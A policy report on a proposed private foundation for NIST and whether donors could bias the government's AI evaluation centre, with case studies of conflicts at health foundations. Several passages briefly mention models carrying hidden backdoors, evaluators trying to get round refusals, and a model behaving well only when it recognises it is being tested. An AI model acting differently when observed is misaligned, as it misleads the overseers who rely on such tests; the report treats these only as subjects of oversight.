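# Private donations to public evaluation bodies and the independence of AI safety testing

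## What agency-related foundations are and why one is proposed for AI testing

An agency-related foundation is a nonprofit organisation that Congress creates to raise private money for a federal agency's work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each have one. The foundation is outside the government, has its own board and staff, and can take donations from individuals, charities and companies, including companies with a stake in what the agency finds. *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (Brazille, 2024) counts twelve such nonprofits since 1959. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the model, counts seven because it includes only foundations that support research and starts its count in the 1980s.

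Since 2024 a group of legislators from both parties has tried to create an agency-related foundation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. NIST houses the government's small centre for AI evaluation, which means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. Under the legislators' bill, the companies that build those models could donate to the foundation, as could philanthropists with strong views about AI. This report examines whether such donors could steer public testing towards the questions or answers they prefer.

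### Why Congress creates foundations, and how the money moves

Federal agencies work under rules that don't apply to private laboratories. Congress funds them one year at a time. Federal hiring rules and pay limit what they can offer specialists, procurement law slows each new contract, and other rules restrict their dealings with companies and foreign bodies. A foundation avoids much of this because it spends private money under its own rules. The Institute for Progress reports that the research foundations have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar they received. That federal dollar mostly subsidizes administration, so the ratio measures fundraising success and doesn't show what donors wanted in return.

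The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* describes the basic design that the foundations share, though they differ in detail. Each is a charity for tax purposes, so donors can deduct what they give. Each has an independent board with members from industry, universities, advocacy groups and the agency, and must publish accounts and undergo audits.

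A donor can let the foundation spend the money as it sees fit, or can make a restricted gift, which the foundation may spend only on a named purpose or recipient. Donors can also make in-kind gifts, such as computing credits, staff time or access to a model. These matter more in AI evaluation than in most fields, because testers need a great deal of computing power and access to the model, and a large developer can supply both.

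The foundation can then give the money or property to the agency for its own staff to use. It can also pay people to work inside the agency, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal law on temporary assignments, lets a nonprofit lend staff to the government. Or it can keep the money and run a project itself by paying outside researchers, organising a consortium of companies or offering a prize. Different rules can apply depending on the route. Under the NIST bill, money that the foundation transferred to NIST would be subject to the limits on federally funded research, while the foundation's own bylaws would govern much of what it spent directly.

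Anyone along this path who must judge impartially may also have a reason to keep a donor happy. This is a conflict of interest, in which the duty to be impartial competes with a financial or other stake in the result. The usual defence is a firewall, a set of rules that keeps donors out of decisions about a study's design, choice of researchers, conduct and publication.

### The existing foundations

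Congress authorised the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) in 1990, and it began work in 1996. It pays for fellowships that bring scientists to the NIH, and it manages research partnerships too broad for the NIH to run easily alone. These include the Biomarkers Consortium, which looks for measurable signs of disease, and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FNIH managed a joint effort by agencies, universities and drug companies to find treatments and vaccines.

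The CDC Foundation dates from a 1992 law. It has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 and supported about 1,400 public health programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It is best known for emergency relief. It opened a Covid-19 fund in January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and raised nearly $600 million. It used the money to distribute more than 8.5 million pieces of protective equipment and hire over 3,000 extra health workers.

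The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress created in 2007, supports the FDA. It launched a programme called IMEDS so that users outside the FDA could also use Sentinel, an FDA system that pools electronic health records from across the country to watch for harm from drugs and other medical products.

The newest agency-related foundation is the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, which serves the Department of Energy. Congress authorised it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but its first board took office only in May 2024. That delay of almost two years suggests that a NIST foundation could also be slow to start, although its supporters promise speed.

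### NIST and its AI testing centre

NIST is a measurement agency, not a regulator. Its scientists work out how to measure things accurately, and industry uses the measurements to write technical standards, which are mostly voluntary. For example, it calibrates the sensors that measure rocket thrust. In AI, the agency developed an early database for testing image recognition, ran comparative tests of face recognition software and wrote a widely known framework for managing AI risk. It employs about 3,400 people and hosts some 2,700 guest researchers, whom it calls associates. The Institute for Progress describes it as a "trusted, neutral convener" for industry, and a donation scandal would put that reputation at risk.

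The Biden administration set up the AI centre as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to act as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including checking them for hidden backdoors, and has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released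 in June 2026.

Two features of this remit are relevant to donations. Developers take part by choice, so CAISSI depends on their goodwill even without donations. The remit also names some risks as examples and does not rank the rest, so someone has to decide each year which tests to build.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, used the same figure and put it at about one-eighth of the British counterpart's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

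The administration has requested $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*, who start from a slightly higher base of $11.0 million. The increase would pay for testing commercial systems, studying Chinese models and tracking AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects earmarked by members of Congress. AI testing is thus one of the few parts of the agency for which the White House wants a much larger budget.

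The figures proposed in Congress range more widely. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into permanent law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure. An authorisation only permits spending, and an appropriations act must provide the money. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators published their draft bills for the science agencies, including NIST, on 12 November. The government was then running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science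 Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described negotiations as still under way. In early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, CAISSI had no settled budget for that year.

### The case for a NIST foundation

Supporters argue both that NIST has too little money and that federal funding, whatever the amount, moves too slowly and brings in too few experts. The two claims often appear together, but they depend on different evidence.

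NIST is short of money. Congress cut its base budget by 8 per cent in fiscal 2024, and Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who sponsors the House bill, said that recent budgets "have not fully funded their critical work". The Federation of American Scientists says NIST has received less than it requested every year since fiscal 2022. In *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*, the Senate sponsors, Coons, Young and colleagues, blame tight funding for delayed standards, ageing buildings and staffing problems. Private money would help, and there seems to be plenty of it. The Federation cites an estimate that large philanthropies and individual donors had already given about $1.5 billion to AI work.

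All the supporters say that donations should supplement appropriations and never replace them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said so in its endorsement in House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), and left it to the foundation's board to prevent conflicts of interest. But this does not bind appropriators, who may see a well-funded foundation as a reason to give less. The argument that AI testing needs donations because it is short of public money would also lose most of its force if Congress voted anything close to Obernolte's $100 million.

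Speed would still be a reason to have a foundation. Congress has to guess a year ahead which AI capabilities will need testing, and such guesses can be badly wrong. The Institute for Progress gives the example of expert forecasters who predicted in June 2021 that AI would reach 50 per cent on a benchmark of competition mathematics problems by 2025. AI reached that score 11 months after the forecast. A foundation could hold an emergency fund and pay for new tests as soon as a surprising model appeared, much as the CDC Foundation raised money for Covid-19 before most governments had reacted. However, setting up the foundation could itself be slow, as it was for the Energy Department's foundation.

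Pay is probably the strongest argument for a foundation. The leading AI companies pay many times what a federal scientist earns, and evaluating a frontier model takes the same skills as building one. The Institute for Progress proposes that the foundation run a fellowship to place well-paid specialists inside NIST temporarily. FNIH and the foundations for agriculture and defence research run similar schemes. A foundation could also pay for health insurance and travel for NIST's guest researchers, which the agency cannot do, and give them computing power.

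Prizes are a smaller part of the case for a foundation. NIST can already offer them, but the head of the agency must personally approve any prize above $1 million, and prizes have made up about 0.1 per cent of NIST's research spending since 2011. The Institute for Progress proposes that the foundation hold a public competition for harder AI benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model can carry out scientific research by itself.

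The foundation could raise large sums relative to CAISSI's budget. The current bill would let NIST give it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. If the foundation matched the average return of $67 per federal dollar, it would raise roughly $34 million to $84 million annually, three to eight times what Congress now gives CAISSI. This estimate is crude because the average comes from other fields and the money would serve all of NIST. But even a single $5 million gift for AI testing would make up a third of a combined $15 million budget.

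The endorsements suggest who might donate. Microsoft and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt backed the House bill in 2024, and Google appears on the Senate sponsors' list of endorsers. Groups worried about what such companies are building also gave their support, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which endorsed the House version. An endorsement commits nobody to donate, but these organisations hold strong and conflicting views on what a government tester should look for. The two think tanks that argue hardest for a foundation both warn about conflicts of interest and cite trouble at the existing health foundations.

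### The bill since 2024

The NIST foundation bill is the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, which would create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). Stevens introduced the first version in June 2024 with Obernolte's support. The House Science Committee passed it by voice vote on 13 June, according to committee Republicans' *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024). Two Democratic and two Republican senators filed a companion bill on 8 July, as MeriTalk's *NIST Foundation Bill Gets Senate Companion* reported. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

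The sponsors of the 2024 bill introduced a new version in both chambers on 1 April 2025. The 2024 bill authorised $1.5 million a year for five years to run the foundation. The new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), instead lets NIST's director transfer a smaller sum from funds that Congress authorises for NIST anyway. It also requires a plan for the foundation to support itself within five years, so the foundation's staff would have to seek donors from the start.

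According to GovInfo (2025), the government's official record, the new bill has not advanced since it was referred to committee on the day of its introduction, although six more House members, three Republicans and three Democrats, have since signed on. The tracker behind AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists only the introduction. The House Science Committee did not include the bill in the AI package it approved in June 2026, even though Obernolte, the bill's co-sponsor, led much of that package. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

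### Outcome bias and agenda bias

A donor could influence AI testing in two quite different ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

Outcome bias is a funder's influence on the result of a study or test. For example, a developer might pay, through the foundation, for a test of whether its new model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. If the result is borderline, the evaluators might make fewer attempts to get round the model's refusals because they know who is paying, and then wrongly report that the model offers no meaningful help.

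Agenda bias is a funder's influence on which questions get studied or tested at all. Suppose the developer makes a restricted gift of $5 million for cybersecurity tests, an area where its model has strong safeguards. The evaluators do the work well and publish every result, including the embarrassing ones. They had also meant to test whether the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, but nobody has funded that work, and the people who could have built the test are busy with cybersecurity. A year later, all the centre's published reports are true, but the public still does not know whether the model behaves well only when it knows it is being tested.

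A test body can therefore report every result honestly and still serve its donors' preferences. Open data, methods fixed in advance and independent replication help make the answer to a question reliable, but they don't address how the question was chosen. A second laboratory that repeated the cybersecurity tests would get the same results. To detect the steering, an observer would have to compare the tests the centre ran with those it would have run without the gift, and there is no record of the latter. Readers can also easily mistake a dozen reassuring reports on one danger for reassurance about the model as a whole.

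Even a well-meaning philanthropist who fears that humans will lose control of AI could skew the testing programme as much as a company could, and might be right about where the danger lies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the foundation tell donors explicitly that their money will not buy a "specific project focus". Taken literally, this would rule out most restricted gifts, and some donors would presumably give elsewhere.

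If an earmarked gift pays for new staff and new tests and leaves the existing plan alone, it does no harm and the public learns more. It does harm when it pulls scarce staff away from work that the centre's own experts thought more urgent. That is a serious possibility at a centre with $10 million a year, and more so if skilled evaluators are as hard to hire as the foundation's supporters say.

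## What the law lets donors do

Congress has written rules on donations for the three health foundations, and the NIST foundation bill borrows much of their wording. All three statutes are in the U.S. Code, the FNIH's in U.S. Code (2022), the CDC Foundation's in *Establishment and duties of Foundation* and the Reagan-Udall Foundation's in *Establishment and functions of the Foundation*. The table compares them with the U.S. House of Representatives bill of 2025, whose Senate companion has almost the same wording. The Comptroller General, listed in the last row, heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

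| | FNIH | CDC Foundation | Reagan-Udall Foundation | NIST foundation bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the board | Members of Congress and agency heads chose the first board from a National Academy of Sciences list; the bylaws govern later choices | A temporary committee chose the first board, which fills its own vacancies | Four health agency heads chose 14 members from outside lists; the board fills vacancies | NIST's director chooses the first 11 members, from a National Academies list if there is one; the board fills vacancies |
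| May donors sit on it? | Yes; members may come from "affected industries" | No rule against it | No rule against it; regulated industries hold 4 of the 14 original seats, with a 30 per cent cap if the board grows | No rule against it; companies and philanthropy are both among the groups to be represented |
| May donors restrict gifts? | Yes, with no required limit | Yes, with no required limit | Yes, within "appropriate limits" in the bylaws | Yes, within "appropriate limits" in the bylaws |
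| What must the foundation disclose? | Source and amount of money gifts, and any restrictions, in a yearly public report | Source and amount of money gifts, and any restrictions, in a yearly public report | Source and use of all funds, in a yearly report to Congress and the FDA | Donors' names, a description of their support and any restrictions, in a yearly public report |
| Who must step aside? | Board members, officers and staff with a financial interest, including a relative's or an employer's | Board members, officers and staff with a financial interest, including an employer's | Staff, fellows and trainees, under federal conflict-of-interest standards; no rule for board members | Board members, officers and staff with a financial interest, including a relative's or a connected business's |
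| Who audits? | Yearly audits, open to the health secretary and the Comptroller General | Audits every two years, open to the same officials | No audit clause, though the foundation posts audit reports | Yearly audits, open to the commerce secretary and the Comptroller General, who must also evaluate the foundation within five years |

### Who decides on a gift

Under the bill, a board of eleven voting members would run the NIST foundation. NIST's director would have to seek a list of candidates from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, but could appoint the first board without a list if the director and the Academies did not reach an agreement. The board would then fill vacancies itself, with no role for the Academies, and would have to pick someone who can represent "the same area or entity" as the member who left. A company whose employee left the board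 might therefore expect to keep the seat.

The NIST bill does not limit the number of industry seats on the foundation's board. The Reagan-Udall Foundation has a limit, and its 2021 bylaws complied by allowing at most five industry members on a board of 17. The NIST bill calls for a "broad cross-section" of stakeholders and lists six groups: academia, companies, standards bodies, investors, philanthropy and other nonprofits. If the other five groups had one seat each, companies could hold the remaining six, a majority. NIST's director would be unlikely to appoint such a board but has no vote on later appointments. A foundation for all of NIST would also need people from many industries besides AI.

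The NIST bill would bar Commerce Department employees from voting seats on the foundation's board and make NIST's director a non-voting member, so nobody from the department would vote on a gift either. The CDC's director does not sit on the CDC Foundation's board at all. *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (Gallo, Hogue and Sargent, 2022), a review for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the CDC Foundation presents this as a guarantee of its independence from the CDC. Such rules protect a foundation from its agency, but they protect neither from a donor, and they leave decisions about gifts to people whose job includes raising money. The NIST bill makes it one of the board's duties to "actively solicit and accept" gifts, including from private entities.

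### How far a donor can restrict a gift

The two older statutes don't limit the restrictions donors can place on their gifts. The CDC's director may accept money from the CDC Foundation for general or special purposes. The FNIH statute also gives donors a formal role in choosing who receives its fellowships. Donors and FNIH select the fellows together, on the recommendation of staff in the NIH laboratory where the fellow would work, and the NIH's director must agree. The NIST bill has no such rule, but it lets the foundation pay for fellowships. If the foundation's bylaws copied FNIH's practice, an AI company could help choose the specialists its money placed in CAISSI.

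Congress was more cautious when it created the Reagan-Udall Foundation in 2007. It required the board to adopt bylaws with "appropriate limits on the ability of donors to designate" the use or recipient of their money. The NIST bill uses the same wording as its main defence against agenda bias, and leaves the board to decide which limits are appropriate.

The Reagan-Udall board's decision is therefore the best available guide to what a NIST board might do. In its first bylaws, the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2009) allowed gifts for specific programmes and purposes if they fitted its mission and priorities, and refused only those "too restrictive in purpose or otherwise inappropriate". The bylaws did not define "too restrictive". The board could refuse any gift by majority vote, including for the appearance of a conflict. The foundation's current policy, in *Conflict of Interest*, still accepts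 gifts for specific purposes and lists commercial entities as possible donors.

Under one of the 2009 rules, individuals, charities and the government could pay for the foundation's general running costs, but "other entities", a category that would include companies, could pay only for projects. The rule kept the foundation from needing corporate money to stay open. Perhaps unintentionally, it also limited the donors with the clearest commercial stake to the kind of gift most likely to shape the agenda.

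The bylaws partly made up for this by requiring outside review. Before the board approved a project, a majority of the independent experts reviewing it had to find it objective, scientifically valid, feasible and likely to advance the FDA's mission. Projects with budgets of $250,000 or less could have a shorter review. These checks are useful against outcome bias but weaker against agenda bias, since a sound project can still be a low priority.

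The NIST bill leaves out two requirements in the Reagan-Udall statute that would help. Congress required the Reagan-Udall Foundation's bylaws to provide for peer review of grants and contracts, and it made releasing data one of the foundation's duties. The NIST bill only calls for a strategic plan, due within a year, that describes how its foundation will be transparent about awards and research priorities and how it will take public comments on those priorities. The bill would not require the foundation to publish the results of the tests it pays for.

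### Personal conflicts and the foundation's own need for money

The bill's recusal rule is fairly strict about individuals. An officer, employee or board member may not take part in deliberations on any matter that would "directly or predictably" affect their own finances, those of a relative, or those of a business in which either has an interest. The rule also covers matters that would affect a company with which the person is negotiating a job. This is relevant in AI because developers want to hire the same people who are qualified to judge an evaluation.

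But neither it nor the other recusal rules would cover a board member with no personal stake who votes for a gift because the foundation needs the money. The FNIH statute comes closest, since it requires the board to adopt policies that keep staff and members from having a "divided allegiance" as well as a financial conflict. Even this requirement addresses a person's loyalties, not an organisation's dependence on a donor.

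The bill's funding terms would make such dependence more likely. The yearly transfer from NIST is optional, and the foundation must plan to support itself within five years. Transfers to FNIH and the Reagan-Udall Foundation once had the same range, $500,000 to $1.25 million. In March 2022 Congress raised the range for both to between $1.25 million and $5 million a year, and their agencies must pay at least the minimum. By then the Reagan-Udall Foundation was more than a decade old and still drew on public funds. Gallo and colleagues calculated that it had raised or received nearly $21 million since 2009, including $1 million to $1.25 million from the FDA in each year since 2016. A NIST foundation would have less assured public support than these two have now and would have to plan to do without it sooner.

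The bill also exempts the foundation from the federal advisory committee law, which requires groups that advise agencies to have balanced membership, meet in public and keep open records. The exemption matters because the bill directs the foundation to bring together people from NIST, universities, companies and nonprofits "to develop activities". In a private meeting, developers could suggest which tests the foundation should pay for before anyone had offered a gift.

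### One gift, clause by clause

The developer in the earlier example offered $5 million for tests of cybersecurity, an area where its model has strong safeguards. Suppose that it also requires the foundation to hire a particular contractor to build and run the tests, and that one of the developer's executives sits on the foundation's board.

The bill would not stop the developer from giving, even if CAISSI was testing its models at the time. The developer could probably also restrict the gift to cybersecurity. The board would have to apply its own "appropriate limits", but cyberattacks are among the risks that CAISSI is supposed to study. Under rules like the Reagan-Udall Foundation's, a gift that fits the agency's mission is acceptable unless it is too narrow. The gift would also meet the requirement that the board keep the foundation's work consistent with NIST's programmes.

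A donor's choice of contractor is easier to challenge. The clause on limits covers the recipient of a gift as well as its use, and the board must have a policy for selecting contractors, so it could forbid donors to name one. The 2009 Reagan-Udall bylaws came close to this by requiring the foundation to advertise each opportunity widely, put the proposals through peer review and have the board approve every award. Under the NIST bill, a board could adopt the same procedure or let the donor choose.

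The executive would have to stay out of the discussion, because the gift and the tests would both affect the developer's finances. The other ten members could still approve the gift, knowing that $5 million was four times the most NIST could give the foundation in a year and that the developer might give again.

NIST's control over a gift would depend on where the foundation sent the money. If the foundation transferred the gift to NIST, the agency could refuse it, and federal rules on research would apply if it accepted. If the foundation paid the contractor directly, NIST would have no right to refuse. The bill would still bar anyone at the foundation or in its programmes from exercising administrative control over a federal employee, which would protect CAISSI's own staff from orders. But if CAISSI came to rely on the contractor's tests, the developer would have influenced its work without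 giving anyone an order. FNIH has less freedom, because its statute forbids activities independent of the NIH's research programmes.

The foundation's bylaws and activities must not "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of any government agency or programme. A strict board could refuse the gift under this broad clause alone, since a developer would be paying for a favourable choice of test. But the same wording has long bound FNIH, where it did not prevent controversy over the alcohol industry's money for a trial of moderate drinking or a football league's gift for brain research. The bill also leaves the board to judge whether its own conduct appears to compromise the integrity of an agency or programme.

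If the board accepted the gift, the public would eventually learn of it. The foundation's annual report would have to name the developer, describe the support and say that it was restricted to cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the report would have to give the amount, which the FNIH and CDC Foundation statutes require for gifts of money. Each report covers the previous fiscal year and is due by 1 February. If the foundation followed the federal calendar, it could wait 16 months to report a gift it received in October, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

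The developer could also offer computing credits, staff time or access to the model instead of money. The bill requires the foundation to report "all support" it receives as funds, gifts or property. That probably includes computing credits, but it is less clear whether it includes staff time or access to a model, and the bill doesn't mention in-kind gifts by name. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's 2009 bylaws did mention them, and committed the foundation to posting each one online with the donor's identity.

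### Whether the foundations disclosed their donors

All four texts rely most on disclosure as a safeguard, so it matters whether the existing foundations complied with disclosure rules. In 2018 CrossFit, a fitness company, found that FNIH and the CDC Foundation had listed some donors in their annual reports as "anonymous", although their statutes require those reports to give the source of every gift. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *CrossFit, Inc. Collection Regarding the CDC Foundation's Incomplete Corporate Donor Reports* holds the CDC Foundation's donor lists for 2011 to 2015 and letters about its reporting duty, which CrossFit obtained that August through a Freedom of Information Act request.

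House appropriators took up the concern. According to CrossFit's *FDA’s Reagan-Udall Foundation Continues to Conceal Funding Reports*, Congress passed legislation in late September 2018 that reprimanded both foundations, which it had created, and directed them to disclose "the source and amount of all monetary gifts". The statutes already required this disclosure, and Congress acted after a private company had found the problem.

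CrossFit and the nonprofit U.S. Right to Know (2018), which investigates the food industry, sued the Department of Health and Human Services on 4 October 2018. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the NIH and CDC foundations, which are legally outside the government, so the plaintiffs sued the department that oversees the two agencies. They wanted records of how the agencies had decided what the foundations' annual reports had to contain. The department released internal emails and the parties settled. CrossFit maintains that the emails show continued efforts to conceal donations, and that both foundations kept hiding donors' names after Congress intervened.

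That is one side's account. The case was about access to agency records, so even a judgment might not have settled whether an anonymous listing breaks the law. A donor may also have an innocent reason for anonymity, such as a dislike of publicity. But the statutes make no exception for such donors, and a reader who sees "anonymous" can't tell whether the donor is a private individual or a drug company. The episode is good evidence that a clear duty to disclose can go unmet for years, but weaker evidence that anyone was hiding improper influence.

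CrossFit made a similar charge against the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which now says that its annual report accounts for all its funds and lists individual contributors. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a section on sponsors and donors. The foundation also points readers to its tax filings, but charities may remove donors' names from the public copies.

The NIST bill is better drafted on this point. It requires the foundation to "identify the persons or entities" that gave support, which would make it hard to list a donor as anonymous, and the annual audit must include a full list of donors and their restrictions. A developer could still give to another charity that then gave to the foundation, and the report might name only the second donor. The bill has no penalty for an incomplete report. Like the health foundations, the NIST foundation would be outside the government,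 so anyone who suspected an omission would probably have to ask the agency for its records, as CrossFit did.

### Oversight from outside

Federal agencies must follow several laws that generally don't apply to foundations. Gallo and colleagues list the Freedom of Information Act and laws on inspectors general, internal financial controls, public meetings, and the publication of contracts and grants. Supporters of foundations see many of these rules as red tape. Critics reply that without them outsiders can't easily check whether an organisation is serving its public purpose or "particularized interests". The review treats this as a trade-off, and the CrossFit case supports that view, because the exemptions that let a foundation act quickly also made its donors hard to trace.

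Congress also has fewer means of control over a foundation than over an agency. It influences agencies mainly through their budgets and Senate confirmation of their leaders. Foundation directors don't need confirmation, and Congress has little budgetary influence over a foundation funded by donations. The NIST bill's goal of a self-supporting foundation would therefore save public money but weaken Congress's control.

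Most of the money also seems to stay outside the agencies. According to the review's analysis of tax filings, FNIH gave the NIH $22.7 million in assistance in 2019 and $13.3 million in 2020, although it had raised an average of about $50 million a year since 1996. The CDC Foundation transferred $9.8 million and $16.5 million to the CDC in those two years, while its long-run fundraising average was roughly $60 million a year. These comparisons are rough because annual fundraising varies widely, but they suggest that the foundations spend most of what donors give under their own bylaws. If a NIST foundation did the same, the bill's rule applying federal research limits to transferred money would cover only a minority of its spending.

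Audits fill only part of the gap, because they mainly cover a foundation's finances. In 1993 Congress told the Comptroller General to audit whether FNIH was complying with its statute. It repealed that requirement in October 1996, the year FNIH began work. The NIST bill would require a similar review, but only once, within five years. That review would evaluate how the foundation operates and how well it achieves its mission.

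Gallo and colleagues set out four options for Congress: a general law letting any science agency create a foundation, separate foundations designed case by case, wider powers for the agencies themselves, or no change. They did not recommend for or against new foundations. The NIST bill takes the case-by-case approach. Wider powers for NIST would keep the money under federal rules on records and contracts. They would address some of the same problems as a foundation, such as the limits on prizes and on support for guest researchers, but would do less about federal pay.

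## Conflicts at the NIH foundation

FNIH has twice taken money from an industry with a large stake in the research being funded. Alcohol companies agreed to cover most of the cost of a trial of moderate drinking, and the National Football League (NFL) gave money for research on brain injury. Emails that later became public show that officials and researchers planned the alcohol trial with the donors' hopes in mind. Most of the fault in that case lay with NIH staff, who bypassed the foundation.

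### The alcohol trial

Many observational studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. Alcohol may protect the heart, or the non-drinkers may include people who gave up because they were already ill. A randomised trial can separate these explanations because chance decides who drinks. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH15) would have been the first large and long enough to do so. Researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people to one drink a day or none for an average of six years, at a cost of $100 million.

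The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of the NIH that funds alcohol research, backed the trial. Its officials thought the study was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money. NIH policy forbids staff to ask companies for donations, but FNIH can ask, so the proper course was to leave the fundraising to the foundation.

Two university researchers approached Diageo, one of the largest spirits producers, in 2013. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) traces what followed through emails in the June 2018 report of a working group that advised the NIH's director. Diageo brought in trade associations. The International Center for Alcohol Policies, a nonprofit sponsored by alcohol producers, then collected questions from other companies. Between June 2013 and February 2015, researchers,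 institute officials and executives exchanged emails, held conference calls and met over meals and drinks.

In 2014 the researchers and officials pitched the trial to executives. Officials said it could supply the kind of proof doctors would need before recommending alcohol as part of a healthy diet, according to Dyer (2018) in *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*. The New York Times later found travel vouchers showing that public money had paid for scientists to attend such meetings, according to Carome (2018) in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen.

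The executives asked whether breast cancer would be a secondary outcome, whether the trial should exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate a negative result. They also discussed placing trial sites in countries that mattered to particular companies. Before anyone had enrolled, one researcher reassured them that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

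Some officials knew they were close to breaking the rule on donations. One warned a colleague that presenting anything to industry could count as soliciting a gift, "which we absolutely cannot do". The working group concluded that several staff members hid key facts from colleagues and from FNIH. *NIH Disbands Alcohol Clinical Trial Because of Scientific and Ethical Breaches* (2018), a blog post by a public health researcher who had campaigned against the trial, reproduces that finding. The contacts with industry took place before FNIH had approval to raise money for the trial, so the foundation began with donors whom others had already courted.

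The officials also steered the grant. In its formal response, NIH (2018) acknowledged that two or three researchers helped shape the funding announcement while staff were still writing it, and then led the project. The institute did not present the announcement at an open meeting of its advisory council, where potential competitors might have noticed it.

Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged $67.7 million through FNIH. MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question* reports that pledge along with the $20 million of public money that NIH's alcohol institute planned to add. FNIH named the five donors on its website, but the trial's website did not. The public registry of clinical trials listed only the alcohol institute as sponsor, so a volunteer who looked up the study there would have thought it was purely a government project.

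The New York Times reported the companies' role in July 2017. Kenneth Mukamal, the lead investigator, told the paper that the team had "literally no contact with anyone in the alcohol industry" in planning the trial. The emails contradict this. Recruitment began in February 2018, and in March the newspaper published its account of the meetings with executives. Francis Collins, then NIH director, ordered two reviews, and in May the NIH suspended enrolment with 105 participants in the trial. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew on 9 June. On 15 June the working group recommended ending the trial, and Collins closed it that day. By then the project had spent $11.8 million of the private donations, according to Healio (2018).

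Carome objected that the NIH had investigated itself. Collins picked the working group's members and made his own deputy its chair. The office that ran the other review, which the NIH has not published, also reported to him. The working group still criticized the alcohol institute harshly, but it left open whether anyone in Collins's own office had known, and self-investigation is a bigger problem for that question.

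### How the design favoured one answer

*Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017), the trial's protocol, set a single main outcome, which was the time until a participant died of any cause or first had a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke from a blocked artery, a hospital stay for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) or a procedure to reopen an artery. Apart from death, these all involve narrowed or blocked arteries, where earlier studies suggested that alcohol might help. Diabetes, the main secondary outcome, also seems less common among moderate drinkers.

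Heart failure, cancer and strokes caused by bleeding didn't count towards the main outcome unless they were fatal. The protocol listed these as adverse events with known links to alcohol, along with irregular heartbeat, serious falls and road accidents. Staff would record them, and a safety board could stop the trial if they became too common among the drinkers. But the researchers planned no formal test of whether a daily drink caused them, and had not made the trial large enough for one.

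The trial would have been much better at detecting a benefit from drinking than an increase in breast cancer. Mukamal expected 2.6 per cent of abstainers to reach the main outcome each year and wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 18 per cent reduction. At those rates, about 560 of the 3,900 abstainers would have had an event within six years, against about 470 of the drinkers, a difference large enough to distinguish from chance. The protocol also cites a 10 per cent increase in breast cancer risk from one drink a day. About half the participants would have been women. If 0.35 per cent of the abstaining women developed breast cancer each year, the trial would have seen roughly 41 cases among abstainers and 45 among drinkers over six years, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

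The six-year follow-up could also have missed cancers, which can take much longer to develop. The rules allowed the safety board to stop the trial early if the benefits were clear, which would have shortened the follow-up further.

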